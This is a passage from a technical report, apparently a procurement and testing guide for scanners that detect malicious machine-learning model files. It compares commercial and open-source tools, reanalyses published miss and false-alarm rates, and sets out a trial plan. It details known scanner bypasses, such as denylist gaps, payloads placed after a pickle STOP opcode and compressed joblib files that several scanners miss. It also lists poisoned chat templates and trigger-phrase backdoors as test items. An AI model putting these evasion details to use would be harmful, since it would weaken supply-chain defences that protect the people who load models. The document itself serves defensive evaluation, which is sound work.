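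| HiddenLayer | Yes | PyTorch, other pickles, safetensors, GGUF, ONNX, Keras, TensorFlow, NeMo | 2 GB for a local file reference; larger files through object storage | Local disks, Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Azure storage; GitHub Actions |
| JFrog `malicious-scan` | Not stated | PyTorch, other pickles, Keras, NumPy, SavedModel, GGUF | None given | Local disks; build systems that can run the command |
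| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | No, for the hosted scan | Pickle, TorchScript, safetensors, GGUF, ONNX, HDF5, TensorFlow | 10 GB per file | Azure Machine Learning; Azure DevOps, GitHub |
| Cisco AI Defense | Not stated | "Multiple file formats" | None given | Customers' model registries and repositories |

Palo Alto's limit of 1,000 files could affect very large training jobs, because a distributed PyTorch checkpoint from a job with 1,000 processes would contain at least 1,001 files. None of the published format lists includes the `.metadata` pickle in these checkpoints. A scanner may recognise it from its contents, but the team would need to test this.

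Palo Alto also claims in its datasheet that its scanner connects to the model registries MLflow, Kubeflow and Vertex AI. Its scanning guide does not list them as sources, so customers may have to export a model to a local disk or a supported store before scanning it. HiddenLayer's GitHub connection seems to have few public users, as devops-actions' *Model Scanner* (2026) found it in three repositories. HiddenLayer's container matters more because it can run in almost any build system.

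### What a subscription adds

Suppliers emphasise their threat research. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Model Security* cites the company's malware analysis service, WildFire, and findings from huntr, a community of researchers who look for flaws in AI software. This research can directly match a public model to a known attack, but it helps with a private checkpoint only when the supplier turns it into a general rule, such as a check for a new dangerous import, and the customer receives the update.

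Subscriptions also make it easier to apply one policy across many teams. Palo Alto's customers can set different rules for downloaded and internal models, and choose whether each rule blocks a model or only records a warning. AIRS Labs' *Module 4*, a training course on the product, sums up the benefit as "Same detection, different enforcement" and lists custom policies, blocking, private-model scanning and access control as the paid additions to the free results on Hugging Face.

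Audit records are a stronger reason to pay for a commercial scanner than they may appear. Palo Alto records who ran each scan, which scanner version they used and which rules failed, and can send the log to the customer's other security tools. With an open-source scanner, the team has to collect this information itself. Either way, the log will not include checkpoints that somebody loads without scanning.

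The supplier's support staff should help when an alarm is hard to explain, but they may ask for the file. The team should agree in advance what it can send. For an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint, the supplier can often investigate a suspicious import using only `data.pkl`, so the team doesn't have to send the weights. That file still reveals tensor names and shapes, and therefore much of the architecture.

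A scanning service can also go down. Palo Alto promises its API will be available 99.9% of the time, which allows nearly nine hours of downtime a year. If a training run cannot restart until the service approves a checkpoint, an outage could leave expensive machines idle. The team needs a second scanner, or a rule for handling outages, before one happens.

Palo Alto, HiddenLayer and JFrog do not publish prices for model scanning, so a buyer has to request a quote. The quote should state whether the price depends on the number of scans, files or users, or on the amount of data, because a training team can produce thousands of files in a day. Microsoft charges nothing extra for model scanning during the preview, but it requires other Defender plans that can cost money, and it may require a different licence once the preview ends.

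The suppliers publish no miss rate or false alarm rate from an independent test of their current products. They report how many formats they support or how many models they have scanned, neither of which measures accuracy. Palo Alto's rule for backdoors checks a model's architecture files, so it does not test for backdoors trained into the weights.

A buyer should also ask what the supplier plans to develop. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026, but *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the money is for protecting AI systems while they run, especially coding agents. The investment makes the company more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee much work on its file scanner. A contract can set a minimum period for rule updates and give the customer the right to export its scan records if the product changes or is discontinued.

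## What published tests of the scanners found

Several research teams have measured how often scanners miss malicious checkpoints and how often they flag harmless ones, and their results differ widely. Published false alarm rates for ModelScan, for example, include 0%, 6.3% and 100%. Most of the disagreement comes from which files each team tested and how it counted alarms. Nearly all the tests used pickles, and most of the harmless files were finished models from public sites, which tend to be simpler than the raw checkpoints a training run saves.

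### Results on the PickleBall files

The most useful test set is the one Kellas and colleagues built for PickleBall, because other teams have since run more scanners on it. Its 84 malicious files include real ones and ones that researchers made. Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools in 2025. In November 2026, Ali and Case tested newer versions of the open-source scanners on the same files, along with their own dynamic scanner, ModelShield (*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*).

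| Tool | Tested by | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 9 | 16 |
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | Ali and Case | 9 | 16 |
| Picklescan 1.0.4 | Ali and Case | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | Ali and Case | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | Ali and Case | 82 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case | 37 | 0 |
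| DynaHug | Ali and Case | 0 | 252 |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | Kellas and colleagues | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0 | 51 |

ModelScan's miss rate was 10.7% and its false positive rate was 6.3%. The PickleBall paper says at one point that ModelScan had no false positives, but its table lists 16. Ali and Case also found 16 and traced them all to `getattr`, which also appears in many `training_args.bin` files. Picklescan had 16 false positives for the same reason.

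One of the 84 files labelled malicious is the sentiment model `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, which Ali and Case, like Qin and colleagues, found to be harmless. None of the static scanners that Ali and Case ran flagged it. Excluding that file, ModelAudit missed one malicious file, Picklescan missed four and ModelScan missed eight.

ModelScan missed payloads mainly because its denylist had gaps or because the file fetched the payload from elsewhere while loading. In one file, the payload was in a second pickle program after the first STOP opcode, and ModelScan stopped reading before reaching it. Kellas and colleagues point out that an ordinary load would not have run that payload either.

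Of the three denylist scanners, ModelAudit caught the most malicious files, but it also flagged 36% of the harmless ones. According to Ali and Case, its pattern for the PyTorch flaw CVE-2026-24747 matched ordinary dictionaries of weights. It also reported weaknesses that depended only on a library's version, and mistook parameter names in TorchScript files for dangerous Python functions. None of these alarms is evidence of a payload. A team that relies mainly on ModelAudit will probably need to write exceptions for its own checkpoints before it can block files automatically.

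The two dynamic scanners with no false alarms each missed more than 40% of the malicious files. ModelTracer overlooked payloads that only read or wrote files, because it does not treat file access as suspicious. Ali and Case looked into each of ModelShield's 37 misses:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message | 23 |
| The test machine lacked a package that the payload needed | 5 |
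| The payload needed Windows | 4 |
| The payload was broken or referred to a missing file | 4 |
| The file was harmless and wrongly labelled | 1 |

ModelShield detected the five files in the second row once the researchers had installed the packages. They argue that none of the 37 misses was a classification error, since ModelShield recorded no harmful behaviour in any of them. This describes the tool fairly, but an organisation would still want to know about a checkpoint that prints a stranger's message on loading, because somebody has put code in it. The import checkers caught most of these files, so a team that uses a dynamic scanner should also run a static one.

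DynaHug, a dynamic scanner that learns what normal loading looks like, had been trained on text-generation models and flagged all 336 files. A training team could have the same problem with any detector that was not trained on checkpoints like the team's.

The restricted loaders stopped every malicious file. Weights-only mode also blocked 95 harmless models, all from four libraries: Flair, the audio library PyAnnote, and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. It loaded all 157 models from the other 12 libraries. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were in the two YOLO libraries, mostly because the files referred to the library's classes by inconsistent names.

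A team that trains language models might therefore see far fewer blocked files. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested weights-only mode in PyTorch 2.9.1 on 3,000 popular text-generation models, and the mode blocked 54 of them (1.8%).

### Why ModelScan's false alarm rate ranges from 0% to 100%

Four studies besides the original PickleBall test have measured ModelScan's false alarms:

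| Test | Harmless files | Flagged by ModelScan |
|---|---|---|
| Pradhan and colleagues, version 0.8.7 | 3,000 text-generation models that Hugging Face's scanners had passed | 0 |
| Qin and colleagues, latest version at the time | 706 models from Hugging Face, of which it could scan about 497 | 21 (4.2% of those scanned) |
| Ali and Case, version 0.8.8 | 252 PickleBall files | 16 (6.3%) |
| Ohayon and colleagues, same code as 0.8.7 | 648 files from Hugging Face | All |
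| Ohayon and colleagues, same code as 0.8.7 | 255 PickleBall files | All |

The 0% false-alarm rate comes from how Pradhan and colleagues chose their files. They wanted models that were almost certainly harmless, so they took the most-liked ones and skipped any that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged. Those scanners include Picklescan and Guardian, the commercial relative of ModelScan, so the selection had already removed most of the files that would have caused false alarms. Picklescan also flagged none of the 3,000 files. Choosing files this way was reasonable for collecting clean models, but the results provide almost no information about how often either scanner flags a harmless file.

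Qin and colleagues started with 685 pickle-based models that had no valid Hugging Face scan result and added 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 706 by hand and found nothing malicious. ModelScan flagged all 21 "unsafe" models and none of the others that it could scan, so its 4.2% false-positive rate depends on how many wrongly labelled models the researchers added. Most of the 21 were YOLO models that use `getattr`.

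They also recorded how many files each scanner could process. ModelScan processed 69.8% of the collection, which included nine malicious test files, and Picklescan processed 97.5%. Picklescan's false alarm rate was much higher, at about 25%. A team that compared only false alarm rates would prefer ModelScan without noticing that it had failed to process about 30% of the files.

The 100% figure is the least believable. Ohayon and colleagues counted a file as malicious if ModelScan's "Total Issues" field showed anything other than zero. Counting even minor findings as detections could raise the rate, but the version they ran flagged nothing in the 3,000-model test. On the PickleBall files, two other teams found that ModelScan passed 236 of 252 harmless models. The 100% seems more likely to come from an error in running the scanner or reading its output than from the scanner flagging everything.

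The 6.3% figure is the best supported of these, because two teams obtained it on the same known files. It still depends on the mix of libraries in that collection, so a team that works with YOLO models will probably see more false alarms, and a team that stores plain language-model weights will probably see fewer.

Hugging Face's labels give some idea of how often scanning raises alarms in everyday use. Qin and colleagues found scan results for 8,859 suspected pickle files in popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had marked 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Rejecting every file not marked "safe" would have blocked about a third of them, although "caution" often means only that a file contains an unfamiliar import.

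### Fickling's conflicting results

Test results for Fickling differ even more, which matters because its developers promote it as a way to block malicious files without disrupting normal work. In September 2025, Trail of Bits tested it on clean files from Hugging Face and on copies of such files with payloads added. Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

Outside researchers got very different results:

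| Test | Version | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ohayon and colleagues, own collection | A development copy | 14% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files | A development copy | 43% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 0.1.5 | 2,834 of 3,000 (94%) |
| Qin and colleagues | Latest at the time | 99.6% of those it could scan |
| Ali and Case | 0.1.11 | 252 of 252 |

The results probably differ because the tests used different parts of Fickling. Trail of Bits tested the allowlist that Fickling's loading hook enforces, which the company had built from 3,000 popular machine-learning files. Pradhan and colleagues instead used Fickling's general safety analysis, and Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist that permits only a few built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`. Almost any PyTorch model would fail a check against that list.

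A longer allowlist would not fix the general analysis by itself. When Pradhan and colleagues expanded the list to include everything that PyTorch's weights-only mode permits, Fickling still flagged 2,374 of the 3,000 harmless models. Nearly all of those failed a separate check on how the pickle program uses its values.

Trail of Bits' result may also be better than the hook would achieve elsewhere. The company took its clean test files from the same site as the files it used to write the allowlist, and does not say in its announcement that it kept the two sets apart. Neither the 1% nor the 94% is likely to apply to a training team's own checkpoints, so the team should test the hook on those.

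Pradhan and colleagues also made 3,000 malicious models. Fickling was the only approach they tested that caught all of them, but it also flagged almost all the harmless models.

Ali and Case's figures for Fickling are hard to reconcile. They report that it could not parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes, which would explain why it caught only two of the 84 malicious files. But they also report that it flagged all 252 harmless ones. Fickling should have caught most of the malicious files if crashes counted as alarms, and flagged few harmless PyTorch archives if they didn't. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, Fickling crashed on only 24 of 3,000 models, so the problem probably lay in how Ali and Case ran it or scored the failures.

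### SafePickle's comparison with other scanners

Ohayon and colleagues tested SafePickle, their opcode classifier, against five existing tools on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. They summarise each result with an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + falsely flagged)

On the PickleBall files, ModelScan caught 75 malicious files, missed nine and falsely flagged 16. These counts give an F1 score of 150/175, or 85.7%. F1 depends on the share of malicious files in the test, so scores from different collections are not comparable.

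| Tool | Malicious files caught | Harmless files passed | Printed F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePickle, random forest | 87.5% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Picklescan 0.0.30 | 97.5% | 0% | 19.2% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 0% | 18.7% |
| Fickling | 57.1% | 85.7% | 62.8% |
| ClamAV 1.5.1 | 3.8% | 99.9% | 7.2% |
| VirusTotal, hash lookup | 7.7% | 99.8% | 14.0% |

ClamAV and VirusTotal missed more than 90% of the malicious files, which supports using antivirus software only as a supplement. The other rows need more careful interpretation.

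The researchers trained SafePickle on part of the collection, so they tested it on the rest. Its reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it caught 14 of the malicious files and raised four false alarms. Those counts give an F1 score of 82.4% for malicious files. The printed score is 90.0%, which matches the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless files. Picklescan's and ClamAV's printed scores match the formula for malicious files alone. SafePickle would still come first if every score were calculated the same way, but its lead would be smaller.

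Fickling's row seems to cover only a small part of the collection. Its three percentages are consistent with each other only if Fickling gave a verdict on 77 or 154 of the 727 files and the researchers left out the rest.

Picklescan's 0% is also odd, because the same version passed 92.6% of the harmless PickleBall files in the same study. For the test that produced the 0%, the researchers may have collected mainly files that scanners were already flagging, but they describe the collection only as models from a range of fields. The 0% is not a reliable estimate of how often Picklescan passes harmless files.

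Ohayon and colleagues then tested SafePickle on the PickleBall files without retraining it, which better indicates how it would handle checkpoints from an unfamiliar organisation. The abstract reports an F1 score of 81.22% for SafePickle and 76.09% for PickleBall. It leaves out the higher score, 86.79%, that the paper's table gives for Picklescan, the free scanner Hugging Face already used.

SafePickle's lead over PickleBall is doubtful too. SafePickle caught 93.0% of the malicious files but passed only 60.8% of the harmless ones. Those rates give an F1 score of about 59% on the 82 malicious and 255 harmless files that the researchers list. Picklescan's score may also be slightly too high, because its percentage is consistent with a test on 71 malicious files, not 82. If it failed on the other 11 and those counted as misses, its score would fall to about 81%.

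SafePickle's false alarm rate was about 3% on its own collection but 39% on the PickleBall files. Training it on PickleBall files brought the rate there down to about 4%. A team that wanted to use such a classifier would therefore have to train it on the team's own checkpoints, and also find or make malicious examples.

A small additional test used five real malicious files. SafePickle detected all five, Picklescan and ModelScan four each, Fickling one, and ClamAV and VirusTotal none. The files were not a random sample of malware, since the researchers chose one of them, a joblib model, because Hugging Face's scanners missed it.

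### Tests by developers and smaller studies

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. One contained a reverse shell that had gone undetected for three days, with 108 downloads. The researchers then ran the other scanners on the 41 models:

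| Scanner | Share detected |
|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 93% |
| Fickling | 80% |
| Picklescan | 56% |
| ModelScan | 29% |

These models are closer to what an organisation might download than most test files are. Picklescan and ModelScan did much worse on them than on the PickleBall files, of which they caught 94% and 89% respectively. Many of the PickleBall files have been public for years, so the scanners' developers have had time to add detection for the functions those files use.

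The comparison favours ModelShield, however, because the set contains only models that ModelShield had detected. It would leave out any payload that did nothing visible during the test. The percentages therefore show what share of these detections the other scanners also made. Nobody knows how many malicious models all the scanners missed.

The same difficulty affects the test of DITTO, the scanner that uses a language model to judge a shortened trace. Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Over three runs, DITTO missed no malicious files and flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score was 96.6%, compared with 77.6% for the best existing scanner. However, 715 of the files came from the researchers' own study of other scanners' weaknesses, including the 21 models that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled and nine malicious files that exposed known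 gaps. DITTO would probably still do well on another collection, though its lead might shrink.

Promptfoo published a much smaller comparison of its own product in June 2025. Webster, in *ModelAudit vs ModelScan*, tested ModelAudit 0.1.0 and ModelScan 0.8.5 on 11 files:

| | ModelAudit | ModelScan |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle files analysed | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Settings files analysed | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
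| Archives analysed | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| PMML files analysed | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Files with at least one issue | 8 | 3 |
| Total issues | 16 | 3 |

The test confirms that ModelAudit reads more formats. The totals exaggerate the difference, because ModelAudit often reported two issues for one attack, one for the dangerous import and one for the REDUCE opcode that called it. An alarm about REDUCE adds little, since harmless checkpoints use the opcode too. Only one of the five pickles was harmless, too few to measure a false alarm rate. A test like this would not have revealed the 91 false alarms that Ali and Case later found.

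*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026) is a more independent study, written for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Nice added malicious code to models saved in three common ways and examined them with Python's pickletools, Fickling, ModelScan and Picklescan. Some tools flagged too many harmless models, and others missed poisoned files in certain formats. Nice concludes that an organisation should not rely on a single tool to decide which models enter its registry. The larger tests support this, since no open-source scanner had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms.

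### Run times

Most scanners are fast enough that their speed should rarely decide the choice. These are the published times per file:

| Tool | Time per file | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.04 seconds | Ohayon and colleagues |
| Picklescan | 0.17 seconds | Ohayon and colleagues |
| ModelScan | 2.8 seconds | Ohayon and colleagues |
| VirusTotal, hash lookup | 3.1 seconds | Ohayon and colleagues |
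| ClamAV | 11.9 seconds | Ohayon and colleagues |
| Picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling | 0.16 to 0.25 seconds | Qin and colleagues |
| DITTO | 4.2 seconds | Qin and colleagues |
| ModelShield | 12.3 seconds (median) | Ali and Case |

ModelScan took more than ten times as long in one study as in the other, even though it ran on a server in the slower test and a laptop in the faster one. The difference may come from whether the researchers restarted the program for each file, since loading Python and its libraries can take longer than reading a small pickle.

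Ohayon and colleagues also list PickleBall at 14 seconds per file, which is misleading. The exact figure, 14,000.42 milliseconds, appears to add the 14 seconds PickleBall needs once per library version to the 0.42 milliseconds of extra loading time per file.

ModelShield finished 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds. It loads and runs each model, so scan time should grow with the size of the weights. The largest file in the DITTO benchmark was 31.7 gigabytes, so a team with 70-gigabyte checkpoints would have to time the scanners itself.

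### Picklescan's record of flaws

Researchers have reported more ways to bypass Picklescan than any other open-source scanner. Sonatype, a software security company, disclosed four flaws in 2025. The flaws were a dangerous function missing from Picklescan's denylist, a reliance on file extensions, and errors in reading ZIP archives. Picklescan's maintainers had fixed all four by version 0.0.23.

JFrog reported three more flaws later that year. Picklescan could use the wrong method to read a file, stop scanning when an archive was damaged, or miss a dangerous import because it compared names too strictly. Version 0.0.31 fixed these flaws. More advisories followed in 2026, mainly for dangerous functions missing from the denylist. Teams that use Picklescan should run version 1.0.4 or later.

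The versions tested affect how to read the results. Ohayon and colleagues used PickleScan 0.0.30, which still had the three flaws that JFrog reported, while Pradhan and colleagues used 0.0.32. Pradhan and colleagues also tested Fickling 0.1.5, before its developers fixed a gap in its safety check in 0.1.7.

Picklescan's long list of published flaws does not by itself make it worse than other scanners. Hugging Face runs it on every upload, so researchers have a strong reason to study it, and the developer has usually fixed the flaws they found. ModelScan has fewer published flaws but missed more malicious files in both of Ali and Case's comparisons. However, an organisation that installed Picklescan at the start of 2025 and never upgraded it would be exposed to every flaw described here.

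### Independent evidence on commercial scanners

No independent study covered here gives a miss rate or false alarm rate for a paid scanner from Palo Alto Networks, HiddenLayer, JFrog, Microsoft or Cisco. The closest evidence comes from the commercial scanners that Hugging Face runs on public uploads.

Pradhan and colleagues uploaded a handful of their malicious models to Hugging Face, and the scanners from JFrog and Protect AI flagged none of them. The researchers did not upload more because thousands of malicious models would have put other users at risk and might have got the researchers banned. The joblib file in the SafePickle study is another example of a miss. These cases show that commercial scanners can fail, but not how often, because there are only a few files and researchers built or chose them to defeat scanners.

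Buyers can't use ModelScan's results to predict how Palo Alto's product would perform either, because the paid product has newer detection methods. Its false alarm rate could also differ between customers, depending on which rules they set to block a model.

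## Run a trial and choose between open-source and commercial tools

Published false alarm rates for the same scanner differ so much that an organisation has to measure the rate itself. A trial might take one engineer two weeks, mostly to collect files, which the team can reuse to check each new version of the chosen scanner. The trial should include free tools even if the organisation expects to buy a product, so that the team can see what the paid product would add.

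### Step 1: collect the organisation's own checkpoints

The trial needs several hundred checkpoints that the team believes are harmless. The number of different training scripts matters more than the number of files, because a script tends to save the same kinds of object each time it runs. If a scanner flags one of a run's 240 hourly checkpoints, it will probably flag the rest, so testing them adds very little.

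An organisation with 50 training scripts could take the first, middle and last checkpoints from two runs of each script, 300 in total, and add 100 models that staff have downloaded. The collection should cover every format in use, including distributed checkpoints with their `.metadata` files, adapters, `training_args.bin` and finished models. Checkpoints from runs that crashed and resumed, and from old library versions, are also worth including.

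Nobody can be certain that all of these files are harmless. Kellas and colleagues couldn't be certain about their 252 harmless models either, so they chose popular ones, looked at existing scan results and investigated unexpected imports by hand. A training team can do better because it has the code that saved each file and can check every import against that code.

### Step 2: add test files and known malware

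The team should make a few inert test files for each kind of payload it worries about. Each file needs a harmless counterpart that uses the same feature, so that the trial shows whether the scanner detects the payload or only the feature. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) used this design for Keras. It used three models, each saved in both Keras formats: one without a Lambda layer, one with a Lambda layer that did nothing and one with a malicious Lambda layer.

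| Payload | Inert test file | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle code | Checkpoint that creates an empty file when loaded | The same checkpoint as the script saved it |
| Pickle code in another container | The same test in an older PyTorch layout and a compressed joblib file | Clean models in those layouts |
| Keras Lambda layer | Layer that creates an empty file | Layer that returns its input unchanged |
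| Custom model code | Python file that creates an empty file | Ordinary custom architecture |
| Poisoned chat template | Template that adds a harmless sentence after a chosen phrase | Template with a normal system prompt |
| Data after the last GGUF tensor | Model with random bytes at the end | The original model |
| Reference to a local file | `.h5` file that refers to a dummy text file | `.h5` file that holds the same text itself |
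| Trained-in backdoor | Model that gives an odd answer to a secret phrase | Model trained on the same data without the phrase |

Comparing each malicious model with a harmless one that uses the same operations can change the trial's result. Ali and Case found that ModelScan and ModelAudit both flagged some malicious TensorFlow models, but gave identical findings for harmless models with the same operations. Ali and Case therefore did not count those findings as detections.

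Testing only with inert files can understate how well behaviour-based scanners detect real attacks. ModelShield failed to flag many test payloads that only printed a message. So did a version of DITTO in which Qin and colleagues replaced the usual language model with GPT-4.1-nano. It missed 24 of 92 malicious files, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage. A trial of such a tool also needs payloads with visible effects, such as reading a decoy password file or contacting a dummy server on the isolated test network.

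The team can take real malware from published collections. The PickleBall set has 84 malicious files, and Ohayon and colleagues have released their 727 labelled ones. The team should leave out the mislabelled sentiment model and give little weight to a scanner's success on the rest, because scanner developers know those files well.

These samples belong on a disposable machine with no credentials and no route to the organisation's network. Nobody should copy them to the model registry or upload them to a supplier's service without permission. The researchers who tested Hugging Face's scanners with Keras files asked Hugging Face for permission first.

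### Step 3: run every tool under the same conditions

Before the first scan, the team records each tool's version, settings, optional packages and rule date, and then keeps them unchanged throughout the trial. A hosted product may change its rules during the trial, so the team should scan everything within a day or two and rescan a small sample at the end. Tools that use a language model can give different answers for the same file, which is why Qin and colleagues ran DITTO three times. The team should also repeat the trial if the supplier changes the language model.

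Each tool should scan files from the storage it will use in practice. For every file, the team records:

- the verdict and the import or other feature behind it
- the reason for any failure
- the time taken and the most memory used
- the amount of data sent over the network, and where it went

Scans need a time limit, because one that never finishes could hold up the whole queue. ModelAudit never finished scanning three of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found on Hugging Face.

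The trial should also include damaged files and copies with the wrong file extension. *Beyond F1* (2026) tested ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on renamed files and checked whether one scanner could give a verdict when another failed.

### Step 4: count failed scans separately

Files that a tool cannot read belong in their own category, because the tool has neither passed nor flagged them. *Beyond F1* distinguishes between unsupported files, scans that stop early, errors, and findings unrelated to security. A team can use the same categories, and it needs to count the files in each before it compares error rates.

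Qin and colleagues' main test shows how much this matters. ModelScan completed 833 of 1,051 files, and its published rates cover only those. The paper's figures imply these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Could not scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (92) | 76 | 7 | 9 |
| Harmless (959) | 37 | 713 | 209 |

ModelScan's published miss rate is 7 out of 83, or 8.4%. If the organisation loaded files that ModelScan could not scan, 16 of the 92 malicious files would get through, or 17.4%. If it rejected them instead, it would block 246 of the 959 harmless files, or 25.7%, compared with a published false alarm rate of 4.9%. Rejecting them is safer, but a team that chose ModelScan for its low false alarm rate would have far more harmless files blocked than it expected.

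### False alarms in 10,000 checkpoints

Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 checkpoints a month with ModelScan, one of them is malicious, and the scanner's error rates are the same as on the PickleBall files. The expected share of alerts that are real is:

real share = M(1 − m) / (M(1 − m) + Hf)

M and H are the numbers of malicious and harmless files, m is the miss rate and f is the false alarm rate. With M = 1, H = 9,999, m = 10.7% and f = 6.3%, the scanner should raise an average of about 630 false alarms and 0.89 real ones, so only 0.14% of alerts would be real. At 15 minutes per alert, checking them all would take one person nearly 160 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The organisation would still have an 11% chance of missing the malicious file.

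One malicious file a month is a pessimistic assumption for an organisation's own checkpoints. With fewer malicious files, an even smaller share of alerts would be correct. The share is somewhat higher for public models. Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 models from Hugging Face and checked all 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight (1.4%) were malicious.

Most of the 630 alarms would have the same few causes, such as `getattr`, and a training script that triggers an alarm once will trigger it again every hour. Trail of Bits similarly says that once a Fickling user adds an import to the allowlist, the file will pass from then on.

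Suppose the team reviews its common classes and writes exceptions that remove 95% of the false alarms:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per month | about 630 | about 32 |
| Real alerts expected | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.14% | 2.7% |
| Hours to check them, at 15 minutes each | about 160 | about 8 |

The second column assumes that none of the exceptions also covers the malicious file, so an exception for `getattr` has to specify the script and the arguments as well as the function name.

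A stricter approach is to flag every import that is not on the in-house list. The drawback is that when somebody adds a new class to a training script, every checkpoint from that script will fail until someone reviews the class. This can hold up hundreds of files, although the class needs only one review.

To measure the effect fairly, the team should build its list from older checkpoints and test it on those from the latest month. Testing the list on the files used to build it would show almost no false alarms, even if the next code change would cause many.

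### How much a perfect score proves

A scanner that catches all 84 malicious PickleBall files could still have a true miss rate of about 3.5%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n random samples in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Files tested without an error | True error rate could still be |
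|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same table works for false alarms. A scanner that flagged none of 300 harmless checkpoints could still raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000.

The formula is valid only if the test files are a random sample of the files the scanner will check later, and malware collections are not random samples. Kellas and colleagues took 82 of their 84 malicious files from models that two earlier scanners had identified, so attacks that both scanners missed had little chance of being included. Many of the files are also alike. For example, 16 of them only print text. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than 3.5%.

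A small difference in the number of files missed is weak evidence that one scanner is better. ModelScan missed nine of the PickleBall files and Picklescan missed five. Even if ModelScan's nine included all five of those, the two scanners would differ on only four files. If two equally good scanners disagreed on four files, there would be a one in eight chance that all four favoured the same scanner.

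For simple structural checks, a few varied test files are more useful than hundreds of copies. A tool that compares a GGUF file's length with its header should return the same result for identical files, so the team should vary the amount and position of the extra data in each test file.

### Hours for 10,000 files

To convert an average time per file into hours for 10,000 files, multiply the seconds by 2.78. These are the results for one machine working through the files one at a time:

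| Tool | Ali and Case | Ohayon and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Picklescan | 9.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| ModelScan | 9.6 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| DITTO | | | 11.7 |
| ModelAudit | 15.6 | | |
| DynaHug | 26.5 | | |
| ClamAV | | 33.0 | |
| ModelShield | 49.4 | | |

A month has about 720 hours, so any of these tools could keep up on a single machine if the checkpoints resembled the test files. The calculation needs the average scan time rather than the median. Picklescan's median in Ali and Case's test was 0.07 seconds per file, which would suggest 12 minutes for 10,000 files. However, a few files took up to two minutes each, which raised the average to 3.26 seconds and the estimate to nine hours.

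Ali and Case limited each file to 5 gigabytes and left out download time, so their timings don't apply to very large checkpoints. An import checker can often skip the weights, but antivirus software, hash calculations and dynamic scans usually have to read them. Reading 10,000 checkpoints of 70 gigabytes each at one gigabyte per second would take 194 hours, not counting analysis. Extra scanning machines would not help if they all shared the same storage connection.

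Distributed checkpoints are split across many files. A job with 64 processes writes at least 65 files per checkpoint, so 10,000 checkpoints contain at least 650,000 files. Scanning 650,000 files at ModelScan's slowest published average of 3.44 seconds per file would take 621 hours. The team should test whether scanning a whole folder in one run is faster.

The wait before a restart matters more than the monthly total. At the same speed, a single 65-file checkpoint would take nearly four minutes to scan, while the training machines stood idle. The trial should time a full scan of the organisation's largest checkpoint.

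### Running two tools

Nice advises against relying on a single tool, but a second scanner is much less useful if it works the same way as the first. If ModelScan's and Picklescan's misses on the PickleBall files were independent, both would miss the same file only 0.6% of the time. But both depend on lists of dangerous functions, so they are likely to share gaps, and the pair's actual miss rate could be as high as Picklescan's own 6%.

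Ali and Case found a gap that four scanners share. They put a test payload in five kinds of compressed joblib file, and ModelScan, Picklescan, Fickling and ModelAudit missed all five. ModelShield's dynamic scan caught them all. But ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious models that the static scanners found among 10,000. In two of those three cases, the file crashed the loader before the payload ran.

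The best pair is therefore usually a static scanner and either a dynamic scanner or a strict loader with an in-house allowlist. The team should hold a file if either tool flags it or if neither can finish checking it. A second tool also helps when the first fails to finish. In Qin and colleagues' test, Picklescan completed scans of at least 200 of the 218 files that ModelScan left without a verdict.

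Running both tools can produce more false alarms. ModelScan flagged 16 of the 252 harmless PickleBall files and ModelAudit flagged 91, so together they would flag between 91 and 107.

A slower tool can instead review only the files that the first scanner flags. DITTO would need about 45 minutes to review 630 flagged files. It might dismiss many of the alarms, but it could not catch a malicious file that the first scanner missed. Its false alarm rate of 0.7% probably would not apply, because files that trigger another scanner are harder to judge than average. DITTO normally sends part of its trace to an outside language model, so an organisation with confidential checkpoints should run the language model on its own machines.

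### Compare the total cost

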